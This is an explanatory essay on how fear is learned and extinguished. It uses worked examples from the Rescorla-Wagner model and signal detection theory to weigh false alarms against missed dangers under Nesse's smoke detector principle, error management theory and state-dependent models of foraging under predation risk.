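# Learning and unlearning fear: false alarms, missed dangers and the cost of each

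## How danger is learned and what counts as an error

In fear learning, an animal or a person comes to treat a cue (anything perceived that may signal danger) as a warning, and later revises that judgement with experience. Psychologists have studied it for about a century, largely with tones, lights, simple shapes and electric shocks. A learner can err by fearing something harmless or by failing to fear something harmful. These errors differ in how much harm they do and in how easily further experience corrects them, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

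A strange dog bites a woman who had hardly noticed dogs before. Afterwards she tenses whenever one comes near, because she has learned that the cue, a dog within reach, predicts harm. This learning is called *acquisition*. If she keeps meeting dogs and none of them bites, the tension should fade, which is called *extinction*. She may instead start crossing the road and turning down invitations from friends who keep dogs. This is *avoidance*, and it prevents the meetings that could have produced extinction.

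Her case is ordinary. *How many people have been bitten by dogs?* (Westgarth, Brooke and Christley, 2018) reports questionnaire results from 694 people in a semi-rural town in Cheshire, England. About a quarter had ever been bitten, and 57.6% of those reported exactly one bite. More than half of the bites described came from a dog the person had never met. The yearly rate was 18.7 per 1,000 people, though that estimate is based on only 13 respondents and could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 32.

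Each time the woman meets a dog, the dog is either dangerous or not, and she either responds defensively or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. If she backs away from a dog that was about to snap, that is a *hit*. If she reaches out to pat the same dog, that is a *miss*. Backing away from a placid dog is a *false alarm*, and patting it is a *correct rejection*. The hit and the false alarm look much the same to her, because in both cases she backs away and nothing happens.

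### The bite in the laboratory

The standard way to study fear learning is Pavlovian fear conditioning. An experimenter presents a neutral cue (the conditioned stimulus), such as a tone or a coloured shape, and follows it with something unpleasant (the unconditioned stimulus). After a few repetitions, the cue alone sets off defensive responses. Lonsdorf, Menz and colleagues (2017), in *Don't fear 'fear conditioning'*, trace the human version to 1920, when Watson and Rayner made a child known as Little Albert afraid of a rat by pairing it with a loud noise.

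*Measuring fear* (Constantinou, Purves and colleagues, 2021) reports a version typical of current work with people. Seventy-three young adults watched a screen that showed either a small or a large orange circle for eight seconds at a time. For each participant, one circle was the threat cue and came with a half-second shock to the wrist on 9 of its 12 appearances. The other circle, the safe cue, never came with a shock. Experimenters need the safe cue for comparison because people wearing wrist electrodes react a little to anything that appears on a screen, so only the difference between reactions to the two circles counts as learned fear. Extinction began ten minutes later, when each circle appeared 24 more times without any shocks.

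The experimenters measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes the palms sweat slightly. Participants also rated how strongly they expected a shock on every trial, from 1 (certain there would be none) to 9 (certain there would be one), and how each circle made them feel, before the experiment and again at the end. By the final third of acquisition, they rated the threat circle 6.59 points above the safe one on expected shock. The gap fell to 2.07 points in the first third of extinction and to 0.14 in the last third. Judging by their conscious expectations, participants learned the danger and unlearned it within a single session.

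Rats and mice cannot rate their fear, so researchers often measure freezing, the share of time an animal holds still. Lonsdorf and colleagues list other differences that matter when applying findings from one species to another. Rodents typically get a foot shock that they cannot escape, at the same strength for every animal. Human volunteers help set the strength of their own shock beforehand, at a level that Constantinou and colleagues describe as unpleasant but not painful, and they are free to leave. The rodent experiments are closer in severity to a dog bite, but human volunteers can report what they expect and feel.

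A person can also count as having learned fear on one measure but not on another. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* reports that learned skin conductance responses (SCR) appear only in people who can consciously tell the threat cue from the safe one, while a learned increase in the startle reflex does not depend on that ability.

### Fear without a bite, and bites without fear

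Much learning about danger involves no direct harm. The psychologist Stanley Rachman named three routes to fear: experience, observation and instruction. *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* summarizes experiments on instruction in which Field and colleagues told children about Makis, an invented monster that was twelve feet tall and had huge fangs for eating children. The children then reported more fear of it, had stronger physical reactions and avoided it. According to *Watch and Learn*, most early learning about threats comes from seeing someone else get hurt or frightened, or from hearing an adult's warning.

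Bad experiences with an animal also don't always lead to fear of it. Armfield (2007), in *Understanding animal fears*, asked 162 first-year university students about eight animals and found no relation between bad experiences with an animal and fear of it. Fear was associated with seeing the animal as dangerous, disgusting or uncontrollable. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* compared snake-farm experts, firemen and students, and found that the 19 people with a past snakebite scored lower on a snake-fear questionnaire than the rest. This is probably weak evidence about the effect of a bite itself, because those 19 also had far more experience with snakes. A long run of harmless encounters, or whatever drew them to snakes in the first place, could explain the difference. In a small interview study, *A qualitative investigation of the perceptions of female dog-bite victims*, some of the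 women grew warier of dogs in general, but none of the dog owners among them began to worry about her own dog.

A bite seems to be added to a running tally of every encounter with the animal. The best-known formal account of how such a tally might work is a learning rule from 1972.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that a learner changes its expectation in proportion to how wrong that expectation has just turned out to be:

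new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (what happened − old expectation)

"What happened" is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. The difference in the brackets is the *prediction error*. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a single trial changes the learner's prediction. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, use a rate of 0.3 in many of their simulations, which is also the rate used here.

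Start with a learner who expects nothing and deliver three shocks:

- After the first, the expectation is 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30.
- After the second, it is 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.51.
- After the third, it is 0.51 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.66.

Each shock raises the expectation less than the one before, because it is less surprising. If the cue then appears three times without a shock, the prediction error turns negative and the expectation falls to 0.46, then 0.32, then 0.23, so three safe trials do not quite cancel the effect of three shocks. Over many trials, the expectation fluctuates around the true frequency of harm, which would be 0.75 in an experiment with shocks on 75% of trials.

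The rule leaves expectations unchanged when the learner avoids a trial. Paskewitz and colleagues make this explicit in their version, where only cues that are present on a trial gain or lose strength. Suppose the woman's expectation of a bite jumps from 0 to 0.30 after the attack. Ten harmless meetings with dogs would bring it below 0.01, but it stays at 0.30 for as long as she avoids all dogs.

The Cheshire survey gives bites per person per year, not per meeting. Someone at average risk who comes within reach of one dog a day would suffer roughly one bite in 20,000 meetings, so an expectation of 0.30 is several thousand times too high. But if the learner has a fixed rate of 0.3, a few weeks of harmless meetings bring its expectation almost to zero. For rare harms, such a learner alternates between overestimating the danger and giving it almost no weight.

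Paskewitz and colleagues tuned their values by hand, aiming only to reproduce which group of animals shows more fear, not by how much, so 0.3 should not be taken as a fact about people. In one variant of their model, the learning rate for a cue shrinks as the learner meets that cue more often. A bite from one of the first dogs a child meets would then count for more than the same bite after years of living with dogs, which might help explain why the dog owners in the interviews kept trusting their own animals.

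In the full rule, the learner adds up the strengths of all the cues present and compares the total with what happened. If other cues already predict the shock completely, the prediction error is zero and a new cue gains no strength. A cue can also have negative strength, which makes it a signal of safety. The room where extinction takes place can become such a signal and protect part of the original fear from being unlearned. This is one explanation of why extinguished fear can return.

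### Threshold and sensitivity

Even when the woman expects harm, she still has to decide whether to back away or stay put, and the evidence is never quite clear. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, describes decisions of this kind. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a walk on a foggy night. You hear what could be footsteps and half see a shape ahead. Your brain combines the sound, the outline and perhaps a whiff of perfume into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. That quantity varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same, but on average it is higher when someone is there.

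For dogs, the evidence might be a stiff posture, a hard stare or a growl. If we plot the strength of this evidence for every safe dog the woman meets, we get a bell curve. Dangerous dogs give a second bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some friendly dogs growl in play and some dogs bite with little warning. Her *threshold* is the strength of evidence above which she backs away. Her *sensitivity* is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. If both curves have the same width, these two numbers determine how often she makes each kind of error.

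| Distance between the curves | Position of the threshold | Dangerous dogs she backs away from (hits) | Safe dogs she backs away from (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | midway between the peaks | 84% | 16% |
| 2 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation lower | 98% | 50% |
| 2 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation higher | 50% | 2% |
| 3 standard deviations | midway between the peaks | 93% | 7% |

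While the curves are two standard deviations apart, she can reduce one error only by increasing the other. If she lowers her threshold enough to flee nearly every dangerous dog, she will also flee half the safe ones. To reduce both errors, she has to get better at telling the dogs apart, for instance by learning what a frightened dog looks like. A friend's advice to be more careful would only move her threshold, and the curves would overlap as much as before.

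The best threshold depends on how common the danger is and how much harm each kind of error does, and these two factors can conflict. In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, bombs are very rare, which favours a high threshold, but missing one would be a disaster, which favours a low one.

The percentages in the table also don't show what share of her alarms are false. Suppose one dog in a thousand would bite her, and her threshold is midway between the curves. Among a thousand dogs, she will back away from about 160 safe ones and, most likely, the dangerous one. More than 99% of her alarms are false, even though she reads dogs fairly well and has no mistaken beliefs about them. Any detector that looks for something rare using imperfect evidence will produce mostly false alarms unless its threshold is very high.

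The distinction between sensitivity and threshold helps interpret a result about anxiety disorders. Beckers, Hermans and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding clinical fear and anxiety through the lens of human fear conditioning*, report that people with an anxiety disorder mostly learn to fear a threat cue about as readily as anyone else, but respond more strongly to the *safe* cue. A lower threshold alone would tend to raise responses to both cues, so this pattern looks more like low sensitivity, meaning poor separation between danger and safety. In a meta-analysis of seven studies of anxious young people, though, responses to both cues were stronger and the gap between them was normal, which is closer to what a lower threshold would produce. The comparison with signal detection theory is loose, because sweating varies by degree and the theory deals with yes-or-no responses, but the two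 patterns suggest that "too fearful" may describe more than one condition.

### Estimate, threshold and feeling

When someone avoids dogs, at least three separate things could have gone wrong. She may overestimate the chance of a bite. She may estimate it accurately but have too low a threshold for avoiding dogs, given what is at stake, so that she gives up a great deal to escape a tiny risk. Or her estimate and threshold may both be reasonable, but she feels terrified anyway.

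McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, separate the first two with a deliberately extreme example about courtship, which needs little change to apply to dogs. Suppose that 2% of the dogs a man meets would bite him, that he knows this figure exactly, and that a bite would harm him so much that he backs away whenever the chance exceeds 1%. He will back away from every dog, and 98% of the time the dog would not have bitten him. His belief is exactly right, and so is his policy, given how much a bite would harm him. Yet someone who watched him in the park would conclude that he had an irrational fear of dogs.

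Avoidance alone is weak evidence of a distorted belief. In McKay and Efferson's model, a person becomes more cautious if she thinks danger is more likely, if she thinks a miss is worse relative to a false alarm, or if she becomes surer that the two errors aren't equally harmful. Infinitely many combinations of the three produce the same behaviour. She can even become more cautious when one of them shifts towards boldness, if the others outweigh it.

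People's fear of a risk can differ from their own assessment of it. According to *Are children and dogs best friends?*, adults with a phobia of dogs usually know that an attack is unlikely but still feel intense anxiety, whereas a child with the same phobia may really believe that the dog will attack. Accurate information about bites could help the child, but the adult already has it. *Risk as feelings* (2001) argues that such gaps between emotion and judgment are also common well outside the clinic.

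At the end of extinction in the circle experiment, participants expected a shock almost equally little from either circle, but they still rated the threat circle 2.99 points worse than the safe one on a nine-point scale of negative feeling. Before the experiment that gap had been practically zero. Extinction may still have reduced the dislike, which could have been much stronger at its peak, but Constantinou and colleagues took no feeling ratings between acquisition and extinction. The scale also averaged fear with unhappiness and tension, so the gap does not measure fear alone. Feeling did follow expectation to some extent, since participants who went on expecting shocks during extinction tended to dislike the threat circle more at the end (a correlation of 0.35).

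Other work points to a similarly loose connection. Clinical researchers have long measured fear through what people report, what they do and how their bodies respond. They commonly find that these measures disagree at a given moment, which *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* calls *discordance*. *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* tested whether a pattern of brain activity that tracks how afraid people say they are could also distinguish a threat cue from a safe one in conditioning experiments. It also reported the reverse test, and concluded that felt fear and learned threat responses have distinct neural representations.

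Fear is miscalibrated when the estimate does not match the real frequency of harm, or when the threshold does not match how bad each of the two errors would be. False alarms alone, even a long string of them, do not show either mismatch, as the example of the man who backs away from every dog illustrates. To judge whether someone is too afraid, an observer would need to know how often dogs bite, how often the person thinks they do, and how bad a bite and a detour would each be for that person. Conditioning experiments are good at establishing the first two, because the experimenter sets the frequency of shocks and can ask people what they expect, but they less often measure the third. For example, Constantinou and colleagues gave their participants nothing to avoid and no penalty for caution, so their results cannot show where anyone's threshold lay.

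## The case that most false alarms are worth their cost

The man who backs away from every dog in the park is being sensible if a bite would harm him badly enough. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies how evolution shaped disease, similarly argues that panic, pain, vomiting, coughing and the body's other defences often go off needlessly for the same reason that a smoke detector goes off when someone burns toast. A detector that ignored toast would also miss some fires, and a fire does far more harm than a false alarm. In 1994, Nesse and the biologist George Williams gave the name *smoke detector principle* to the claim that a good defence produces many false alarms when responding does little harm and missing a real danger does a lot.

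### The one per cent cut-off

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines an animal that hears a noise a lion could have made. Running away uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, and it protects the animal completely. Staying does no harm if there is no lion, but if there is one, the harm is equivalent to losing 10,000 calories.

If *p* is the chance of a lion, staying costs *p* × 10,000 calories on average. Running is the cheaper choice whenever

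*p* > cost of responding ÷ cost of an unanswered danger = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%.

Suppose a noise comes from a lion 2% of the time. An animal that runs from a hundred such noises burns 10,000 calories, and 98 of its runs are unnecessary. If it ignores all hundred, it meets two lions and loses 20,000 calories.

Few defences protect completely. Nesse deals with this in a fuller paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, by counting only the harm that the response prevents. If running only halved the damage, it would save 5,000 calories and the cut-off would double to 2%.

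In his 2018 paper, Nesse concludes from the 1% cut-off that 99% of responses will be false alarms. In *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, he raises the cost of a miss to 100,000 calories and concludes that 999 in 1,000 panic episodes will be false. Both figures are correct only for cues exactly at the cut-off. The animal also runs from louder noises and from a lion in plain view, when the chance of danger is far above 1%, so fewer than 99% of all its runs are false alarms. Nesse's fuller paper limits the claim to flights "at this response threshold". When he calculates the share over all responses there, he gets anything from a little over a third to 89%, depending on the costs and on how common the danger is.

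### From a probability to a threshold

To use the rule, an animal has to judge the chance of a lion from the loudness of a noise, so it needs to know how loud a noise must be before that chance passes 1%.

Suppose that 5% of the noises it hears come from lions. The strength of harmless noises follows a bell curve centred on 0, and the strength of lion noises follows one centred on 2, with both curves one standard deviation wide. For any strength *x*, the *likelihood ratio* is the height of the danger curve at *x* divided by the height of the safe curve. It measures how much more often lions make a noise of that strength than harmless things do. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

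odds of a lion after the noise = odds before the noise × likelihood ratio.

The odds before the noise are 5 to 95, or 1/19. A 1% chance is the same as odds of 1/99. The animal should therefore run when 1/19 × likelihood ratio > 1/99, which means a likelihood ratio above 19/99, or about 0.19. For any prior chance of danger *p*, the general version is

likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*)/*p* × cost of responding ÷ (cost of a miss − cost of responding).

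This is a special case of the standard formula of signal detection theory. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) sets out that formula with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes.

For these two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at strength *x* is e to the power 2*x* − 2. This ratio equals 0.19 at a threshold of about 0.17, just to the right of the peak for harmless noises. An animal with this threshold runs from 97% of lions and 43% of harmless noises, and about 89% of its runs are false alarms. It runs even from some noises that a harmless source makes five times as often as a lion does.

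The alternatives cost more. The table shows what happens over 1,000 noises, 50 of them from lions.

| When the animal runs | False alarms | Misses | Total cost in calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 950 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Above 0.17 (lowest cost) | 409 | 1.7 | 62,700 |
| Above 1 (midway between the peaks) | 151 | 7.9 | 98,600 |
| Above 2.47 (fewest errors) | 6 | 34 | 343,000 |
| Never | 0 | 50 | 500,000 |

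The threshold that minimises mistakes gives about 40, a tenth as many as the threshold with the lowest total loss, but its total loss is more than five times as large. The midway threshold is hardly better than running from everything.

If the animal learns to tell the noises apart more reliably, so that the danger curve centres on 3 instead of 2, the best threshold rises to 0.95. The false-alarm rate drops to about 17%, the hit rate rises to 98%, and the total loss halves to about 31,200 calories. But more than three-quarters of its runs are still false alarms, because lions are rare.

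Better information does not always reduce both errors, though. In one of Nesse's examples, a miss costs a thousand times as much as a response and a tenth of cues come from real danger. When the distance between the curves grows from two standard deviations to four, the share of dangers missed *rises* slightly, from 0.04% to 0.07%. With the poorer information it was best to respond to nearly everything. With the better information it pays to let the faintest cues go, at the price of a few more misses. (Nesse writes that the false-alarm rate stays the same in this example, but his own figure for the overall share of false alarms, 65%, is possible only if the rate falls from 91% to about 21%.)

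Nesse argues that doctors can usually suppress a cough or a fever safely, because most of the body's alarms are false or stronger than necessary. Occasionally the alarm is real, and a patient given a drug that stops them coughing after surgery can develop pneumonia. A long record of safe prescriptions does not rule out such harm, because a defence that is useful one time in a hundred will seem useless to almost everyone who blocks it.

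### Error management theory

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied the same reasoning to judgements about other people and called it *error management theory*. They argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest because, over evolutionary history, a missed opportunity reduced a man's number of offspring more than a rejection did. They also argued that women tend to doubt men's promises of commitment because a woman who trusted the wrong man could end up raising a child alone.

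*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extended the theory to fear, perception and people's opinions of themselves. Haselton and Nettle argue that wherever one error regularly harmed our ancestors more than the other, natural selection will have left us with a bias towards the less harmful one. In their main example, an animal sees something that could be a snake or a stick, and sticks are nine times as common. The animal loses 1 unit by moving away from a stick and anywhere from 1 to 50 by ignoring a snake. If snakes are almost harmless, it should move only on strong evidence, so the theory does not predict caution everywhere. If it would lose 50 units by ignoring a snake, it should move even when the object looks over five times more like a stick than like a snake. Because sticks are also nine times as common, the object is then about fifty times as likely to be a stick, and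 moving away is still worth it. Haselton and Nettle describe a stick as over five times more likely in this case, but that counts only the object's appearance.

Some useful false alarms seem to come from biases in perception itself. In John Neuhoff's experiments with loudspeakers that moved along cables, listeners judged a sound that was growing louder to be closer than a fading sound at the same distance. If the source might be a predator or a falling rock, it is better to be ready too early than too late.

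Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, collected examples of the same logic from theology, medicine, animal behaviour, international relations and conservation, many by researchers who had not cited one another. They take this convergence as a sign that the phenomenon is robust. It may be weaker evidence than they suggest, because nearly all the works they list are mathematical models or verbal arguments, and researchers in many fields could have derived the same arithmetic without measuring whether animals or people follow it. Johnson and colleagues also reason that biases should be nearly universal, because the two errors will almost never have done exactly equal harm. That makes the theory hard to test unless its users can predict the direction and rough strength of a given bias.

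### Cautious action or false belief

Like the man in the park, Nesse's animal can be cautious without a false belief, since it may run while thinking that the noise was almost certainly harmless. But Haselton and Nettle count someone as adopting a belief if they behave or reason as if it were true, so under their definition the running animal counts as believing there is a lion.

McKay and Efferson object that this argument treats cautious action and biased belief as the same thing, where a biased belief is one that departs systematically from what the evidence supports. Caution is plainly justified when one error does more harm than the other, but economists already had a theory of that in expected utility theory, under which people should weigh each outcome by its probability and value.

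If the cut-off already reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, a distorted belief leads to worse decisions. Suppose the animal in Nesse's example keeps its 1% cut-off but overestimates every danger by a factor of two. It will now run when the true chance of a lion is just over 0.5%, using 100 calories to avoid an average loss of about 50. It has allowed for the harm of a miss twice, once in the cut-off and again in the belief. McKay and Efferson similarly argue that a listener who accurately judged when an approaching sound would arrive, and then chose to get ready early, would do at least as well as one who misjudged it.

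Johnson and colleagues accept the conclusion that false beliefs can be useful only if something prevents the learner from having accurate ones, and they suggest several things that might. An animal cannot keep track of how likely every kind of error is and how much harm it would do, and calculating with those figures would take time and effort. A crude bias might be easier to build and quicker to use, or might need only small changes to mechanisms the animal already had. Natural selection can also get stuck with a workable solution when every path to a better one passes through something worse.

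These constraints are plausible, but Johnson and colleagues mostly list them without measuring them. McKay and Efferson also see a tension with the idea, popular among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of many specialised parts. If selection could adjust the snake detector separately from everything else, it is less clear why selection could not have made it accurate. The reply is that accurate reasoning might need too much brain tissue to be built into every part.

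Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) take a mixed position in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, though they are sometimes grouped with the critics. They criticise recent evolutionary explanations for not separating biases of thought from biases in outcomes, and they call for theories that explain how decision-making mechanisms constrain what can evolve. But they also hold that biases of thought can be optimal. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett defend one class of useful false beliefs, "positive illusions" such as an inflated opinion of one's own abilities. This gives little support to the idea that exaggerating danger is useful.

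Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 670 people in Zurich. In each round, a die roll set a hidden colour, red with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 2/3. Each participant received a private hint that was right 60% of the time and then guessed the colour for money. In some sessions, the two errors cost the same. In others, wrongly guessing blue cost 12 Swiss francs relative to a correct answer, and wrongly guessing red cost 6.

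When a participant's hint points to red, Bayes' rule puts the chance of red at 43%, so blue is still more likely and is the better guess if the costs are equal. With unequal costs, red becomes the better guess once its chance exceeds one in three, so the same participant with the same belief should guess red. People behaved roughly this way. Among those who could not see anyone else's guesses, about 14% of guesses were red when the costs were equal, and the share was about 41 percentage points higher when they were unequal.

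The experimenters also tried to trigger an inherited bias. Some evolutionary theorists think that people are too ready to detect hidden agents because hidden enemies were so dangerous to their ancestors. In some sessions, the instructions described the payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments from an unnamed "we", instead of as income rising and falling. This had no detectable effect on guesses. The result is good evidence that present costs can change behaviour a great deal without any false belief, but only weak evidence against inherited biases. A small change of wording may not have triggered any bias, and the experiment tested for a bias about hidden agents, not a fear of snakes.

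The distinction also affects how we judge a frightened person. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) argue in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* that even if people evolved to overestimate a danger because doing so was useful, an individual's exaggerated belief about it is still false, and may be irrational if she has the evidence to correct it. For example, the usefulness of caution to our ancestors does not justify someone's belief that black cats bring bad luck.

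### When overestimating danger pays

The case for exaggerated fear is strongest when an animal's estimates of danger are unreliable. Johnson and colleagues summarise a 1992 model by Amos Bouskila and Daniel Blumstein in which prey balance eating against the risk of predators and judge that risk by imperfect rules of thumb. Within a "zone of tolerance", overestimating the risk reduced an animal's success only slightly, while underestimating it exposed the animal to a much larger loss. An animal that is bound to misjudge the risk therefore does better to overestimate it. Johnson and colleagues list large errors in estimating risk as a condition for this result.

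Defences such as fever, coughing and vigilance come in degrees, so an animal can mount too much or too little. In Nesse's simplest example, each unit of defence does 0.05 units of harm to the animal, and the remaining harm from the danger is 1 ÷ (defence + 0.1), so each added unit prevents less harm than the one before. Total harm is lowest, at 0.44, with about 4.4 units of defence. It rises to 0.50 with 3 units more and to 0.75 with 3 units fewer, so undershooting by 3 units adds about five times as much harm as overshooting by 3.

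Suppose the animal cannot control its defence precisely and always lands 3 units above or below its target, with equal chances. The target that minimises its average loss is then about 6.3 units, compared with 4.4 for an animal with perfect control. It should aim higher because too little defence does more harm than too much.

This answers McKay and Efferson only in part. An animal that knew how inaccurate its estimates were could add a safety margin to its behaviour and keep its beliefs unbiased. But if an animal has a fixed link between how dangerous the world seems and how hard it defends itself, an inflated sense of danger has the same effect as a safety margin, and natural selection would not favour one over the other.

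Overestimating danger is also not always useful. The ecologist Peter Abrams asked in the title of a 1994 paper whether prey should overestimate the risk of predation, and Johnson and colleagues cite him for the point that the best bias varies in size and direction with circumstances. Nesse gives cases in which harm rises faster with too much defence than with too little. A very high fever can cause seizures, and severe diarrhoea can kill through loss of fluid. When it is uncertain how much defence is needed, the body should then aim for slightly less than would otherwise be best. Whether exaggerated fear is useful therefore depends on whether intense fear can itself do serious harm.

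### Are false alarms cheap?

The 100 calories in Nesse's example are an illustration. He reports finding no data on how well the cues that trigger real defences distinguish danger from safety, and he suggests that anxiety must do little harm compared with the dangers it protects against. But the principle explains frequent false alarms by assuming that each does little harm, so their frequency cannot also be evidence for that assumption. Nesse is more guarded in his later chapter on anxiety disorders. He writes that people seem to lean towards too much anxiety, but that the best level is hard to determine without data linking anxiety to survival and reproduction in ancestral environments.

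If running used 1,000 calories instead of 100, and nothing else in the worked example changed, the cut-off would rise from 1% to 10%. The best false-alarm rate would fall from 43% to about 8%, and at that rate the animal would miss about a quarter of lions. Anyone who ignored the downsides of fear, or counted only the calories it uses, would recommend far too much of it.

In people, false alarms cause suffering and lost opportunities. Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, calls the flood of false alarms normal and optimal, "albeit terribly distressing". The World Health Organization estimated that about 301 million people had an anxiety disorder in 2019. That figure does not refute the smoke detector principle, because Nesse attributes anxiety disorders to failures in the systems that regulate anxiety, rather than to well-set alarms. He thinks random variation in people's genes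 and experiences accounts for much of their vulnerability to these disorders.

But Nesse's explanation of one of those failures is a problem for the claim that false alarms do little harm. He argues that after a panic attack, people react as if they had met a real danger. They become more cautious, and their threshold for panic drops, which makes another attack more likely. Some stop leaving the house, which modern life lets them do for weeks, and when they do go out, the slightest cue sets off an attack. On this account, the harm from a false alarm includes every later attack it helps cause. Other kinds of false alarm make people respond less the next time, which is also harmful.

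Patten (2018), in *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders*, simulated a similar trap. He treats depression as a defence against severe setbacks, which is a contested view, but his model would apply to any all-or-nothing alarm. Simulated people went through about ten years of ordinary weekly stress with a few severe events mixed in. Those with a fixed low threshold did worst when there were no severe events or only two, because they kept responding to ordinary stress. Those with a fixed high threshold did particularly badly when there were six. People who adjusted their threshold to the number of severe events they had met did well in most conditions. But when four events fell in the first half and none in the second, the early events left their threshold too low for the quieter years, and they had many false alarms. Patten illustrated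 these results with individual runs, which show that such a trap is possible but don't measure how often people fall into it.

A precaution can also inconvenience each person only slightly but add up to a large loss overall. Nesse's example is the ban on parking next to fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000, and each driver loses little by parking elsewhere. But over a whole town and several decades, he suggests, the lost spaces might be worth so much that the town would be safer if it put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. He gives no figures for the total, so someone would still have to do the sum to find out whether this is true.

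The response may also risk the harm it is meant to prevent. After hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States on 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 people died on the roads over the following year because they or others had driven instead, about six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four planes. Nesse's ratio justifies caution around a lion because a mauling is far worse for the animal than losing 100 calories. But someone who drives to avoid dying in a plane risks death either way, so driving makes sense only if flying is more dangerous.

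Gigerenzer's estimate depends on how many road deaths there would have been without the attacks, and other researchers have questioned his explanation. In 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues reported a rise in road deaths and impaired driving in the Northeast, the region closest to most of the destruction, and attributed it to stress. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with a state-by-state analysis in which deaths rose more where driving had risen more. The dispute affects how many deaths we should blame on avoiding planes, but it gives us much less reason to think the fear did little harm, since people who crashed because they were frightened and distracted also died from a response to danger.

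The arithmetic behind the smoke detector principle is therefore sound, but whether a particular fear is worth having depends on how much an animal loses by responding. The examples of lions and calories assume that loss rather than measure it. The arithmetic also treats each alarm as a single decision, and Trimmer and colleagues show that the opposite policy can be better for an animal that faces the same danger day after day and still has to eat.

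## The case for bolder responses when danger is constant

An animal that runs from a doubtful noise today will be hungrier tomorrow, and it will have to look for food among the same predators. Trimmer and colleagues therefore modelled a series of decisions. They found that when danger is lasting, as predators become more common, an animal should often demand *stronger* evidence before it flees, whereas standard signal detection theory implies that it should demand weaker evidence.

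### An animal that needs ten units of food

Trimmer and colleagues use what they call *state-dependent detection theory*, in which the best threshold depends on the animal's state, here its energy reserves. The animal burns one unit of energy in each time step. If it forages when no predator is present, it finds two units, for a net gain of one. If it flees, it finds nothing and loses one unit overall. It dies if its reserves reach zero or if it forages while a predator is present, and it can reproduce once it has ten units. As with the lion noises, the evidence has a safe curve centred on 0 and a danger curve centred on 2. The chance of danger is the same in every step.

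Take an animal with five units when the chance of danger is 10%. Fleeing leaves it with four units, whether or not there was a predator. Foraging either brings it to six or kills it. In the model, an animal with four units has an 85.6% chance of living to reproduce, and an animal with six has a 90.4% chance. These chances replace the calories in Nesse's example, and they have the advantage that nobody has to make them up, because they follow from the rules about food and predators. The animal should flee when

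likelihood ratio > odds against danger × (chance with six units − chance with four) ÷ chance with four.

The odds against danger are 9 to 1, and the two extra units make the animal 5.7% more likely to reproduce than it would be with four. Multiplying 9 by 0.057 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.51, so the threshold is 0.67.

If predators become more common, only the odds change in the standard theory, but in the reserves model the value of the food changes too. The table shows both for an animal with five units of reserves.

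| Chance of danger | Odds against danger | Advantage of having six units over four | Best threshold in the reserves model | Best threshold if the advantage stayed at 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 2.4% | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 5.7% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 17% | 0.81 | 0.26 |

As danger rises from 5% to 20%, the odds against it fall to about a fifth of what they were, which favours fleeing. But the advantage of the two extra units grows about sevenfold, because the animal will have to get any food it lacks at four times the risk. This second effect is larger, so the threshold rises. When predators are rare, the animal can run from a faint noise and eat later in near safety, but when they are common, eating later is no safer than eating now.

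At the higher threshold, the animal fails to flee from about 12% of predators, compared with 8% at the lower one. It still flees slightly more often overall, in 34% of time steps instead of 31%, because more of the signals now come from real predators. Someone who only counted its flights would think it had become more timid. To see that it has become bolder, they would have to compare its responses to signals of the same strength.

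Hunger also makes the animal bolder. At 10% danger, the best threshold is 1.20 for an animal with two units and 0.67 for an animal with five. An animal with one unit left will starve if it flees, so it should forage no matter what it hears.

### Where the reversal stops

This result holds only if fleeing uses up reserves that the animal must replace under the same danger. Trimmer and colleagues point out that if fleeing left the animal's reserves unchanged, the standard result would return, and the animal should again be more cautious when there are more predators.

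The best response also depends on how long the danger will last. In one version of the model, the world switches between a more dangerous state and a less dangerous one. If each state tends to persist, the animal should be bolder in the more dangerous state, but if the danger will probably pass soon, it should hide and eat afterwards. In work on mood, the psychologists Daniel Nettle and Melissa Bateson had argued that an animal should set a low threshold whenever danger is likely under current conditions. According to Trimmer and colleagues, that is right only when those conditions are about to change.

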